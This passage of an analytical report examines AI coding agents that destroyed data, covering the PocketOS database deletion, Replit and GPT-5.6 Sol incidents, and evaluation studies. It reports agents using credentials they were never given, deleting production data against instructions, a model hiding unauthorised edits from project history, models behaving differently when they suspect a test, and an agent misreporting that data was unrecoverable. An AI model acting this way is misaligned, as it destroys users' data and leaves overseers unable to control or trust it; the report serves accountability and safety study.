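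A second independent study, *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026), gave four small, freely downloadable models the same tasks on nine database systems. With the default access, which on most systems meant full control, the share of runs that permanently destroyed protected data ranged from 3.0 to 16.8 percent across the models. Much of this was the loss of a backup copy that one task's instructions more or less called for deleting. If only original records count, the range is 1.5 to 8.1 percent, which is still a more than fivefold difference. The choice of database mattered about as much as the choice of model, mostly because only some systems can undo a deletion.

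Kaya and colleagues then repeated the tasks with least-privilege settings, which for most systems they took from the vendor's own guidance. On the Valkey database, the number of runs that lost original records fell from 48 in 432 to none. On PostgreSQL, one of the most widely used databases, it stayed at 21 in 432. The PostgreSQL settings stop an agent from dropping a whole table but still let it delete rows, which many real tasks require. In a task about freeing disk space, some agents that could not empty or drop a table deleted rows from it instead.

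They had also hidden an administrator's password in one of the tables. One model used the password in 20 of the 70 runs in which it found it, and another in 4 of 34. An agent took a similar shortcut at the software company PocketOS in April 2026, when it used a token it had found in an unrelated file, and the company lost its live database as a result. The runs involving the password are few, and the models are far smaller than those companies usually use for this work. Kaya and colleagues did not design the study to rank models, and they did several of these analyses after seeing the first results. But the study is useful here because the researchers varied the model and the permissions in the same experiment, and both made a difference.

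Some tests show smaller differences between models. In SABER, a benchmark cited by Kaya and colleagues, every model took harmful actions more than 54 percent of the time, and models with 397 billion parameters did little better than models with 9 billion. Amazon's claim that it could happen with any tool is true in that no model in these studies is reliably safe, but the studies contradict the stronger claim that the choice of tool makes no difference.

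### From test rates to real work

These percentages don't measure how often an agent will do damage in ordinary use, because testers choose situations in which models are likely to fail. Sol had some misaligned outcome in 18.8 percent of OpenAI's difficult office tasks. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Sol in 73 of them, or 0.135 percent. The two tests count different things, but the difficulty of the tasks probably explains most of the more than hundredfold difference.

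The rate can also change with the details of a test. OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a tempting target that was off limits. According to the system card, Sol attacked that target in 55.4 percent of runs, and in 59.6 percent in a slightly updated version of the test. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 percent for what seems to be the same test. Astra's rate is zero in all three cases, so the order of the two models seems much more reliable than any particular rate.

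Improvements also look smaller in tests closer to real work. Astra's rate of misaligned outcomes in the office test was less than a fifth of Sol's, but in the replayed coding tasks it had 34 serious flags, nearly half of Sol's 73. It was also flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. Anthropic's results had the same pattern, with a tenfold improvement in the simulation and a twofold one in the replays. Someone deciding how much a better model is worth should probably start from the smaller figure.

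One possible reason for the difference is that models sometimes notice they are being tested and behave better. Anthropic reports that when outside testers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to tell real sessions from imitations, it was right 78 percent of the time in one experiment and 74 percent in another. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6 percent of OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but a model can recognise a test without writing it down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw signs of awareness in half of Astra's runs at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either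 way.

Suspicion of a test can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *Alignment assessment cybersecurity incidents* describes a Claude model that repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation while it was attacking systems on the real internet. Anthropic doubts that this belief explains the attack, since the model had clear evidence that the internet was real and acted as if it knew. But if a model is more reckless when it thinks it is in a simulation, some tests will overstate the danger.

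Developers also have a commercial interest in good results, and they decide which tests to run and publish. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's card, objects to both companies' habit of drawing broad conclusions about a model's alignment from tests of mundane tasks. The objection is weaker here because deleting the wrong files is a mundane failure, so it makes sense to look for it in mundane tasks. OpenAI also published results that made its new flagship look worse than the old one, which a company interested only in advertising would have left out.

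### What permissions and models each contribute

The earlier formula for expected loss used a single chance, p, that an agent does something destructive. That chance has two parts, because the model has to attempt the act and the permissions have to allow it:

expected incidents = tasks × chance the model attempts the harmful act × chance the permissions let it through

Suppose a company gives an agent 10,000 tasks that can elicit harmful actions, as Anthropic's scenarios do, and the agent's permissions let through 10 percent of harmful attempts. If we use Anthropic's total failure rates as the chance of an attempt on each task, Opus 4.5 would cause 10,000 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 250 incidents. The other results are calculated the same way, and the last column shows the number of incidents if the permissions let through only 1 percent of attempts.

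| Model | Failure rate | Incidents if 10% get through | Incidents if 1% get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.0% | 250 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.2% | 82 | about 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.8% | 8 | about 1 |

A company running Opus 4.6 can cut its incidents from 82 to about 8 by either switching to Mythos Preview or tightening its permissions tenfold. Doing both would cut them to about one.

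These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The failure rates include ineffective runs, which harm nobody. If we count only destructive runs, at 0.3 percent, Mythos Preview would cause 3 incidents instead of 8. If the new model only halves the rate of attempts, as in the replayed sessions, the company would go from 82 incidents to 41, and tighter permissions would help much more than the upgrade.

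Tightening permissions tenfold is not always possible either, as Kaya and colleagues' PostgreSQL results suggest.

The two chances also aren't entirely independent, although the formula treats them as if they were. Anthropic reports that an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then kept the changes out of the project's history. A model that is both inclined to take shortcuts and good at getting around restrictions raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, even if the deployer has changed nothing.

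A careless deployer can cancel out the developer's work. Suppose the company switches from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, decides that such a careful model needs no limits, and lets every attempt through. It should then expect 10,000 × 0.008 × 1 = 80 incidents, almost exactly as many as before. Something similar happened at Anthropic, where staff used Mythos Preview more widely than earlier models, often with more access and less supervision. Incidents rose even though the rate of reckless actions had fallen. Anthropic attributes this mainly to the wider use, and to a lesser extent to worse behaviour in the early versions. It urged outside organisations given the model not to use it where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

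## Who could have prevented the PocketOS deletion?

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. One company had filled most of the roles in the Amazon case, but here four companies each had one. Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor made the coding tool, Railway ran the servers, and PocketOS was the deployer.

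### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, posted on X the next day. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing changes. When its login credentials did not match, it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk on Railway's servers.

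To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program sends to show that it may give a service commands. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The agent used it in a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway's system deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

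The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers who came to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS's newest customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment service was still billing them.

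Railway recovered the data within about three days of the deletion, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Many people probably saw only the first post, which had more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib (2026) covered the story for ABC News in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both told ABC that the restoration took about 30 minutes once they were in touch. Cooper had already replied to Crane's first public alert, so it is unclear why the restoration took days to start.

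### The model

Opus 4.6 could have asked about the mismatch, left the token it found unused, or checked what was on the volume before deleting it. Any one of these would have saved the database, regardless of what the token allowed. Anthropic also had some warning, since it had disclosed in February that the model had used credentials it had not been given.

Crane expected AI companies to reply that PocketOS should have used a better model, and answered that the company was running "the best model the industry sells". Mythos Preview did much better than Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's tests, but it still sometimes chose the destructive step, and Anthropic had given it only to selected organisations. A more careful model would have made the deletion less likely, but it is hard to say by how much, and the deletion might still have happened.

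Railway's published response takes the model's behaviour as given. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that a next-word predictor "is going to do what a next word predictor does". This is a sensible assumption for a server designer, who has to plan for the worst program that might connect, but it is wrong as a claim about models, because some do damage many times more often than others given the same access.

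### The "confession"

Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and its answer became the most famous part of the story. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. It added, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this answer as "the agent on the record, in writing".

The agent's confession is weak evidence of why it acted. A language model generates an explanation of its conduct from the conversation so far and the patterns it learned in training, as it does any other text. By this point the conversation contained the rules, the command, and the user's question about what had gone wrong. Another model shown the same record could probably have written much the same confession without having deleted anything. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can be sycophantic, producing whatever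 seems likely to appease the user, and an angry user is likely to want an apology. Futurism concluded that Crane's own account is not wholly reliable because it leans on the agent's self-diagnosis.

Some of the agent's confession can be checked against the session record, which would show whether anyone had asked for a deletion and whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation. The record would not show whether the agent "guessed" that the volume belonged only to staging, and the right fix depends on that. If the agent misunderstood how Railway separates staging from production, better documentation might have helped. If it tends to remove whatever is in its way, it might have deleted the volume even with the documentation open.

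The rule that the agent quoted in its confession is also narrower than the confession suggests. It forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user asks for them. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, which the rule does not literally cover. A sensible reader would extend the rule to anything worse, as the agent did afterwards, but this is a less clear violation than ignoring a direct order.

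A better way to find out why the agent acted would be to restore the session to the moment before the agent searched for a token and rerun it many times from there, with the rule present, absent or reworded. Anthropic did something similar with its own staff's sessions. Nobody appears to have published such a test for PocketOS.

### Cursor

According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, as it stood in May, terminal commands (typed instructions to the computer) need the user's approval by default. The request that deleted the volume was a terminal command. If the same default applied in April, somebody at PocketOS should have seen the command before it ran.

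Crane's post does not explain why that did not happen. PocketOS may have switched on automatic approval, which Cursor allows if users accept the risk. In that case, PocketOS had turned off the control most likely to catch the deletion. Someone may instead have approved the command without reading it closely, or the protection may have failed, which would be Cursor's fault. Much of the argument between deployer and tool maker depends on whether automatic approval was on, and neither company seems to have said publicly whether it was.

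Crane does show that Cursor had encouraged people to expect more protection. Its documentation described "Destructive Guardrails" that could stop commands from altering or destroying production environments. In December 2025, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from making changes until the user approves. The agent had kept running commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". But Cursor also warned that its list of pre-approved commands was no "security guarantee" and that users should never choose the mode that runs everything.

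A change at Cursor alone could have prevented the deletion if it had made a person review the command before it ran, but the command was hard to recognise as dangerous. A command that deletes local files is easy to recognise by its name. This one used curl, a common program for sending web requests, and the word "volumeDelete" was inside the text it sent. A user who had let the agent run curl without asking, which is convenient for many harmless jobs, would have allowed this command too. To catch such commands, Cursor would need to inspect what a request does for every service its customers use.

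### Railway's interface

Railway had already solved this problem on its website, where customers had 48 hours to reverse the deletion of a volume. The same deletion through the API took effect at once, and Abdelwahab concedes that there was "no way to undo it". Cooper called the API route a "legacy endpoint", an older route that had never received the delay.

With the delay, the agent would still have taken PocketOS offline, but Crane, who alerted Railway within ten minutes, could have reversed the deletion long before Saturday's customers arrived. Of all the changes the four companies could have made, the delay would probably have given the most protection for the least work. Nobody would have had to judge what the agent was doing or why, and the delay would have worked equally well if a faulty script or a tired engineer had made the deletion.

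Crane wanted a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete alone, and suggested typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would do little to stop an agent, since one that can find the volume can usually find its name. Approval on a separate device would have stopped this deletion if the person holding the device had paid attention. But it would also break the automatic scripts that many customers run, which rely on Railway carrying out authenticated requests immediately, whereas a delay lets those scripts keep working.

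Cooper first replied to Crane that this "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that Railway had "evals", or tests, for it. According to Abdelwahab, Railway runs such tests on the agent built into its website. Cooper may have meant these, but Railway could learn little from them about another company's agent calling the API directly.

The delay covers the deletion of a volume, but it would not help if an agent with a database password deleted the wrong rows, as some agents did in Kaya and colleagues' experiment.

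### What the token allowed

Crane and Railway disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited access. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so "every token is effectively root", meaning that it gave unrestricted access. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed and that PocketOS's token had been created with access to the whole account, the widest access available.

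Railway is right that customers can limit a token to one environment. Its *Public API* describes project tokens that work only in a single environment of one project, such as staging. Crane is largely right that customers cannot limit a token to certain operations. Months after the incident, dimau asked on Railway's forum, in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, for a token that could read but not delete, so that an agent could work with production safely. The accepted answer was that Railway had no such token. mariocodesforfun had asked for the same thing before the deletion, in *API Token Read Only Access*. Railway does let users approve specific permissions when they connect an outside application, but it designed that system for applications that log in on a user's behalf, and PocketOS was managing web addresses from the command line.

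Customers also had trouble finding out what the narrower tokens could do. About two years earlier, another forum user, pascal, had concluded from Railway's setting names that project tokens would not work with the API. They did work, but the documentation had not made this clear. Abdelwahab accepts part of the criticism, writing that "the path of least resistance" led to a token with more access than the work required.

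The right token might not have saved the database. A token limited to staging should have failed against a production volume. But PocketOS wanted this token for managing its web addresses, some of which presumably belonged to the live service. A project token for that job would have needed access to production, and without limits on which operations it could perform, it might still have been able to delete the production volume. Only a token that could change web addresses and nothing else would certainly have prevented the deletion, and Railway does not seem to have offered one for command-line use. PocketOS could therefore still have been exposed even if it had followed least privilege as far as Railway's tokens allowed.

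### Where the backups were

The two accounts of the backups are easier to reconcile. Crane said that Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself, and quoted its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab said that the deletion had made the backups "look unavailable" on the website, and that Railway also keeps copies off-site in case of disasters such as a fire at a data centre. Crane could not have learned of the off-site copies from the sentence he quoted, and for more than 30 hours Railway's staff could not tell him whether they could recover anything.

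If Railway had shown customers these copies and let them restore one themselves, the disruption would have been limited to Friday afternoon. The copies did end the crisis, but the rental companies still faced disruption on Saturday.

### PocketOS

PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another company. This is the strongest criticism of the deployer, because it requires no knowledge of AI agents or Railway's tokens. A nightly copy would have cut the gap in the records from three months to at most a day, and PocketOS could have restored it without waiting for Cooper. PocketOS had a reason to make one because of a warning in Railway's documentation, even if Crane is right that the warning was "buried".

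PocketOS's handling of the token was a more forgivable mistake. The company should not have left a working token where an agent could read it, and deleting the token after use would have prevented the incident. But Crane says that nobody at the company knew the token could delete anything, and that Railway's screen didn't show this when they created it. Cooper's statement to ABC that a "rogue customer AI" had been "granted" a token with full permissions made PocketOS sound more reckless than Railway's own account does. According to Abdelwahab, the agent found the token on the user's machine. PocketOS had given the agent access to its files, and the agent used the token it found there to access the database.

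PocketOS could have prevented the deletion, as a defender of deployer-only blame can fairly point out. But Anthropic and Cursor could each have made a change that might have prevented it too, and Railway could have made it almost harmless. These changes also differ in whom they protect. A backup at PocketOS protects one company, while a delay at Railway protects every Railway customer from this kind of deletion. A model that stops and asks also protects people who don't use Railway, though less reliably.

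### Who changed what

| Company | Changes on record after the deletion |
|---|---|
| Railway | Made volume deletions through the API reversible for 48 hours; delayed the deletion of backups as well; promised to make the choice of token clearer |
| Cursor | Announced nothing in response to the incident; later added automatic review of commands |
| Anthropic | None linked to the incident |
| PocketOS | Offered to work with Railway on its tools; no changes to its own set-up made public |

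Railway made its main repair within days, even though Cooper described the agent as the customer's. An agent can still delete a volume, and somebody still has to notice within 48 hours, so Abdelwahab's claim that "this issue can't happen moving forward" is too strong. The lack of read-only tokens suggests that work on permissions has been slower.

Cursor and Anthropic had made no statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery. ABC had asked both companies for comment, and Live Science had asked Anthropic. Neither company appears to have responded publicly since. They may have investigated privately, and Crane had "contacted legal counsel", which gives a company good reason to say little.

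Cursor's staff did answer other customers. In *Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command*, a user described asking the agent to "sync" a code project on 13 May, less than three weeks after the PocketOS deletion. The agent, which the user had given administrator rights, ran a badly formed command that began deleting the server's whole main drive and removed about 250 gigabytes. Cursor's representative apologised, asked whether commands had been set to run automatically, and said engineers were working on better safeguards for "this class of issue". In another thread, *Critical incident*, Cursor called destructive commands outside the project folder "a known issue" and gave no date for a fix.

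The model in the May case was Cursor's own Composer, so fixing Claude would not have helped that user. A better safeguard in Cursor might have helped both that user and PocketOS. Cursor's *3.6 · Changelog* describes a safeguard of this kind, a mode in which a second AI model reviews commands that are neither pre-approved nor safely isolated. Cursor does not connect this mode with PocketOS, and still describes such modes as "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary".

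Crane's demands follow the same pattern as the repairs. He asked for confirmations, narrower tokens, separate backups, published recovery times, and safety controls that do not depend on instructions to the model. All five are reasonable, but he did not ask Anthropic to change how the model behaves. He had noticed the omission, and wrote that model-level responsibility was "a story I'll write separately" once the emergency was over. He does not seem to have published that post. By the following week the data was back, and Crane told ABC he remained "extremely bullish on AI".

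### Replit's repair

An earlier, similar accident in July 2025 involved Replit, which makes a tool for building software by describing it to an agent. Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, during a freeze when he had told it to change nothing. Enterprise AI World attributed the loss of more than 1,200 records to permissioning. The agent also told Lemkin, incorrectly, that the data could not be restored, which is another reason to distrust an agent's account of its own accident.

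Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and "should never be possible", and did not blame the customer. He announced that Replit would automatically separate customers' development databases from the ones their live applications depend on. The company also promised a mode for planning without changing code, and said it would make the agent search Replit's documentation.

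Separating the development and production databases meant that an agent working in development could make the same decision but destroy only test data. For Replit's customers, this is probably better than a repair to the model would have been, because training only makes such decisions rarer, while the separation protects production data however often they occur. The documentation search came closest to changing what the agent would do, but it was also a change to the tool. Nothing Replit announced would make the underlying model more likely to respect a freeze when used elsewhere.

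Masad's response shows that a company can accept full responsibility without changing the model. Replit could hardly have changed it, because it relied largely on models that other companies had trained. Its safeguard also protected only its own customers. Nine months later, an agent working in PocketOS's staging environment used a stray token to reach a production database through Railway. The two agents may not have shared a defect, since they ran different models in different tools. To find out, someone would have had to compare both models in the same situation, and neither repair required that.

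## How does a developer learn that its model misbehaved?

No one can rerun an accident with a different model until someone reports it. Reports are needed even when a model has been tested before release, because it may behave better when it recognises a test.

News of an accident can get lost at several points on its way to the developer:

incidents the developer hears of = incidents × share noticed × share of those reported × share of reports that reach the developer

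Suppose a model destroys data at 1,000 businesses. If 90 percent of them notice, 10 percent of those complain, and the tool maker passes on 20 percent of the complaints, the developer hears of 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 18 cases. The numbers here are invented, but they show how a developer with millions of users could sincerely call such a problem extremely rare. It could work out the true number only if it knew all three percentages, and developers usually don't.

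### The developer's own monitoring

A developer can search its records for misbehaviour without waiting for a complaint, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding tasks. Automatic monitoring can cover far more sessions than people would report, including those where the user didn't notice the damage.

A developer can be slow to learn that its model misbehaved. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know that its agents had breached Hugging Face until a week afterwards. The agents were taking part in OpenAI's own test, so customer privacy did not prevent OpenAI from finding out sooner. A developer has less information when its agent is working inside another company.

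A monitor may also record a deletion without any sign that it was wrong. In the bookshop, the record would contain a request to clear old orders, a password the owner supplied, and a command that deleted orders. Only the owner knows which of the two databases was live. A monitor could catch the problem if the model had written that it would try the password elsewhere because its first attempt had failed, but there would be no such clue if the model had confused the databases.

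Some sessions never enter the sample. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model to forecast how often it would produce forbidden content, such as harassment. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI could replay only conversations from users who allow the company to use their data for improving models. The forecast didn't cover deletions, but a forecast of deletions under the same policy would also miss every other user's sessions.

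### What business contracts keep out of view

The gap is wider for business customers. OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default. Under its usual terms for companies that build on its models, OpenAI can keep requests and replies for up to 30 days to look for abuse. Some customers can get "zero data retention", which means OpenAI doesn't store their requests and replies after the model answers. These terms are reasonable, because a hospital or a bank could hardly use the models if every session left a copy of its records with another company.

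But if the bookshop notices the missing orders on day 31, the developer may no longer have the session, and under zero retention it never kept it. Without the session, the developer can't replay what happened, as Anthropic could with its own staff's sessions. The developer's customer may still have the record on its own machines, but the developer can investigate only if the customer sends it.

A developer may also be unable to see what its model did when another company supplies the model to customers. Amazon supplies other companies' models through a service called Bedrock, and according to its documentation, those companies cannot see customers' requests or the models' replies. If Kiro was using Claude through Bedrock in December 2025, Anthropic could not have found the Cost Explorer session in its own records. It would have depended on Amazon to share the record, and Amazon had concluded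 that AI was not the cause. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue more generally that agents worsen the existing gaps in what model providers, system providers and deployers know about each other's work.

### Complaints from users

Feedback works well when the user can see the mistake and the developer already has the conversation. OpenAI built one of its tests for factual errors from ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as wrong. Users did not have to write detailed reports for OpenAI to be able to check later models against those mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the August update to ChatGPT, reports that the new version of Sol made roughly 60 percent fewer factual errors on that test than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced.

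Complaints also led OpenAI to a fault in how a model handles files. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes the company's investigation of user reports about Codex, its coding agent. Codex normally changes a file by applying a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. When a patch failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and created it again. This works if both steps succeed, but an interruption between them leaves the user without the file. OpenAI treated the behaviour as a defect in the model and planned to train future models to avoid it. In the meantime, it planned to limit risky sequences of edits in the product.

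Complaints about large deletions are harder to use. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, a report on Codex's public tracker, lasertiger puts the cost at more than $10,000. (Systemd is the program that starts and manages most other programs on a Linux machine.) The tracker's form has fields for the software version, subscription, model and type of computer, so OpenAI can sort complaints by model. This one concerned GPT-6 Sol. But the report is number 59,060 in a sequence that also counts proposed changes to the code, so somebody has to find it among a very large number of entries.

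User reports on OpenAI's own forum can be mixed. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, one user asked GPT-5.4 to move some stored files to another drive and lost about 700 gigabytes. Another reported losing 1.5 terabytes after using GPT-5.6 Sol. A third believed that the problem had spread to a phone and to colleagues' devices, though the agent seems unlikely to have caused that.

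A report from September 2026 suggests that something other than the model was at fault. The contents of a Mac's Documents folder disappeared on the day its owner installed Codex. The user had not turned on full access, and the session log contained no command to delete the folder. The computer's Trash had changed five seconds before the app created its own folder, and before the agent ran any command. The poster suspected the app and offered OpenAI the full log. These posts include no reply from OpenAI. OpenAI would overstate the model's fault if it counted every post in the thread as a deletion by the model, but it would lose some good evidence if it ignored the thread because some of the posts are confused.

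Other customers often decide who was at fault before the developer has looked. After the user Dirk_Peter reported that Codex had deleted data while fixing a "Forgot Password" function, another user blamed a "vague prompt" and linked to advice on using Codex (*OpenAI is deleting Conversation in Codex after making huge mistakes* (2026)). Some users blame themselves. One asked GPT-5.4 to delete unnecessary files in a project folder and watched it work through the whole main drive, then wrote, "It is partially my fault" (*Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*). That user still reported the model, the request and the damage, which OpenAI would need to know whoever was at fault.

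People also tend to complain to the company whose name is on the product. The user whose server lost 250 gigabytes in May wrote to Cursor, which could act on the complaint because it had trained the model itself. If the model had been Claude, Cursor would have had to pass the complaint to Anthropic, and the user would probably never have known whether Cursor had done so.

### The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions

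OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. The next day Matt Shumer, a technology investor who runs OthersideAI, posted on X that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. The post reached about 4.5 million views. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, Shumer's screenshot included the command "rm -rf", which deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. Shumer acknowledged that he had used full-access mode, which lets the agent work directly on the whole computer.

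On 13 July the software engineer Bruno Lemos reported losing a live database. Lemos had asked Sol for seed data (made-up records for testing on a local machine). According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672* (2026), the agent ran the project's tests and then a clean-up command that emptied the table of users and any tables that depended on it. The project's test database address pointed to the live database.

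Lemos's case has a clear configuration error, like the bookshop with the swapped names. An engineer who ran the same tests by hand would have emptied the same tables. But Lemos had asked for data to put into a database, and that request didn't include running the tests or emptying tables. A more cautious model might have asked first, or at least checked the address.

Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, replied for OpenAI on 16 July that the company had looked into "a handful of reports" (Willison, 2026). It found that the deletions most commonly happened when full access was on, with neither a sandbox nor auto-review, and the model tried to change a setting called $HOME, then made "an honest mistake" and deleted $HOME.

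A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can touch. Auto-review adds a second agent that approves or refuses any action that would reach outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* why OpenAI introduced auto-review in April. Until then, users had to choose between approving actions frequently and using full access, which gave up oversight for convenience. By July, Shumer had an option that was safer than full access and didn't require approving every step.

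The $HOME setting tells programs where to find a user's personal folder. Sol apparently wanted a temporary folder and tried to make $HOME point there for a while. But $HOME still pointed to the real personal folder, so when Sol cleaned up, it deleted that folder and the user's documents in it. Sol had full access, so nothing stopped the command. An agent with the same access would have done no harm if it had used a new name for its temporary folder instead of $HOME.

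Sottiaux's explanation therefore includes both the permissions and the model's behaviour. In a longer quotation in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026), Sottiaux adds that this was "not how we want the system to behave", even with full access and no safeguards. Amazon, by contrast, blamed "user error, not AI". OpenAI had a stronger case for blaming the user, since full access is a clearly named mode with known risks, but it still accepted that the model should not have behaved this way.

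The explanation fits Shumer's loss much better than Lemos's. Lemos lost a database on a remote server, and the personal folder on the local computer was not involved. Fixing the $HOME mistake would not have prevented that loss, but a sandbox that blocked network access probably would have. Some of the coverage also made the explanation sound more complete than it was. Sottiaux wrote that the deletions "most commonly" happened in these conditions, but Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* changed this to "almost always".

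Sottiaux also said that such deletions happen "extremely rarely". One Slashdot reader replied that anything people were posting about could not be that rare, because most victims don't post and some are bound by confidentiality agreements with their employers. The reader is right that public posts undercount the deletions, but deletions could still be rare, because so many people use Codex that even a tiny rate would produce some victims. OpenAI published neither the number of deletions it knew of nor the number of sessions, so outsiders can't check Sottiaux's claim.

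### What OpenAI changed

| Part | Changes reported in July and August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Instructions | OpenAI updated the standing instructions and told Codex not to reuse settings such as $HOME for temporary folders |
| Product | It widened the detection of dangerous delete commands, made Codex check the target of a deletion, steered users towards safer modes, and closed a route by which full access could switch on unintentionally |
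| Model | It added training against destructive behaviour |

OpenAI changed the product quickly. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the wider detection to a Codex release on 16 July, the same day as Sottiaux's message. The check on deletion targets followed in August, according to *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (Renascence, 2026), which summarises a report by the news site The Decoder.

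Renascence also mentions how full access could switch on unintentionally, which weakens the case against the users. One Slashdot commenter had written that letting an agent have full access is "your fault", and insisted that the safe settings were on by default, so Shumer must have changed them. Shumer did acknowledge using the mode. But if Codex could enter it without the user meaning to, some of the other victims may never have chosen full access, and that part of the fault would belong to OpenAI as the tool maker.

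Within about a week of the release, OpenAI was partly returning to the cautious instructions it had dropped for GPT-5.6. Removing them may have contributed to the deletions, but OpenAI would have to run Sol with and without them to find out, and it doesn't seem to have published such a test. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* describes the planned change as one to OpenAI's "developer docs", but Sottiaux had written "developer message", which is text that the software sends to the model. The difference matters because documentation helps only the people who read it.

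The evidence that OpenAI changed the model itself is weaker. It comes from an unsigned Daily News summary, *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, which says OpenAI added safety training based on reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good behaviour. OpenAI's August document says Codex was still running the July version of Sol on 6 August. So for nearly four weeks after Shumer's post, only the new instructions and product safeguards protected Codex users. Any retraining reached them later, perhaps only with the next model.

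Like Replit's repair, the safeguards in Codex did not protect people who used the model through another company's tool. Those users would be helped only if OpenAI retrained the model or the tool's maker added a similar safeguard. OpenAI might therefore have ended most of the complaints it received by fixing Codex, while the model continued to misbehave in the same way in other tools.

Public posts clearly reached the developer, at least when the person posting had an audience. OpenAI answered six days after Shumer's post. Forum users who lost files with GPT-5.4 had complained about the same kind of damage before Sol existed, and they got no comparable public explanation. Their cases may have had other causes, but a developer that responds mainly to posts with millions of views will learn about faults late and from an unusual group of users.

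Incident databases don't correct this bias, because they rely heavily on the press. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry in an automated monitor, draws on a news article. The AI Incident Database also built its page on Lemos from published articles. That page names OpenAI as the developer, but the database's page on Kiro leaves out Anthropic. The obvious reason is that Lemos named the model in the complaint, whereas Amazon never said which model Kiro was running.

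### Bug bounties and outside researchers

Software companies have a well-tested way of learning about security flaws. A researcher who finds one reports it privately, the company fixes it, and both then publish the details. Many companies pay for such reports through bug bounty programmes.

This worked for Codex in the winter of 2025. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust found that an attacker could hide commands in the name of a branch (a parallel version of a project) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Codex would run the commands, allowing the attacker to steal the user's access tokens. BeyondTrust reported the flaw in December, and OpenAI had fully repaired it by late January, according to VPNCentral's *OpenAI Codex flaw let attackers steal GitHub access tokens through command injection*. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that OpenAI also limited what the tokens could do and how long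 they lasted, so a similar flaw would do less damage.

A flaw like this is easy to report because the researcher can name the input that causes it, and the company can confirm the repair by repeating the attack before and after. In this case, nobody blamed customers for their choice of branch names.

Lemos had much less evidence to offer. The deletion happened once, in a private project, and the live database no longer held its data. Even if the same session were restored, the model might not repeat the deletion, as Anthropic's replays showed. A report of one deletion is therefore hard to confirm, so the developer needs many reports or one session that it can replay many times.

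When OpenAI launched its bug bounty programme in 2023, it excluded problems with what a model says or does unless they also created a security flaw. It said such problems are not separate bugs that it can fix directly, and sent people to a feedback form instead. Anthropic has offered bounties for "universal jailbreaks", techniques that get a model to ignore its safety rules across many subjects. These bounties do cover the model's behaviour, but only when somebody attacks the model.

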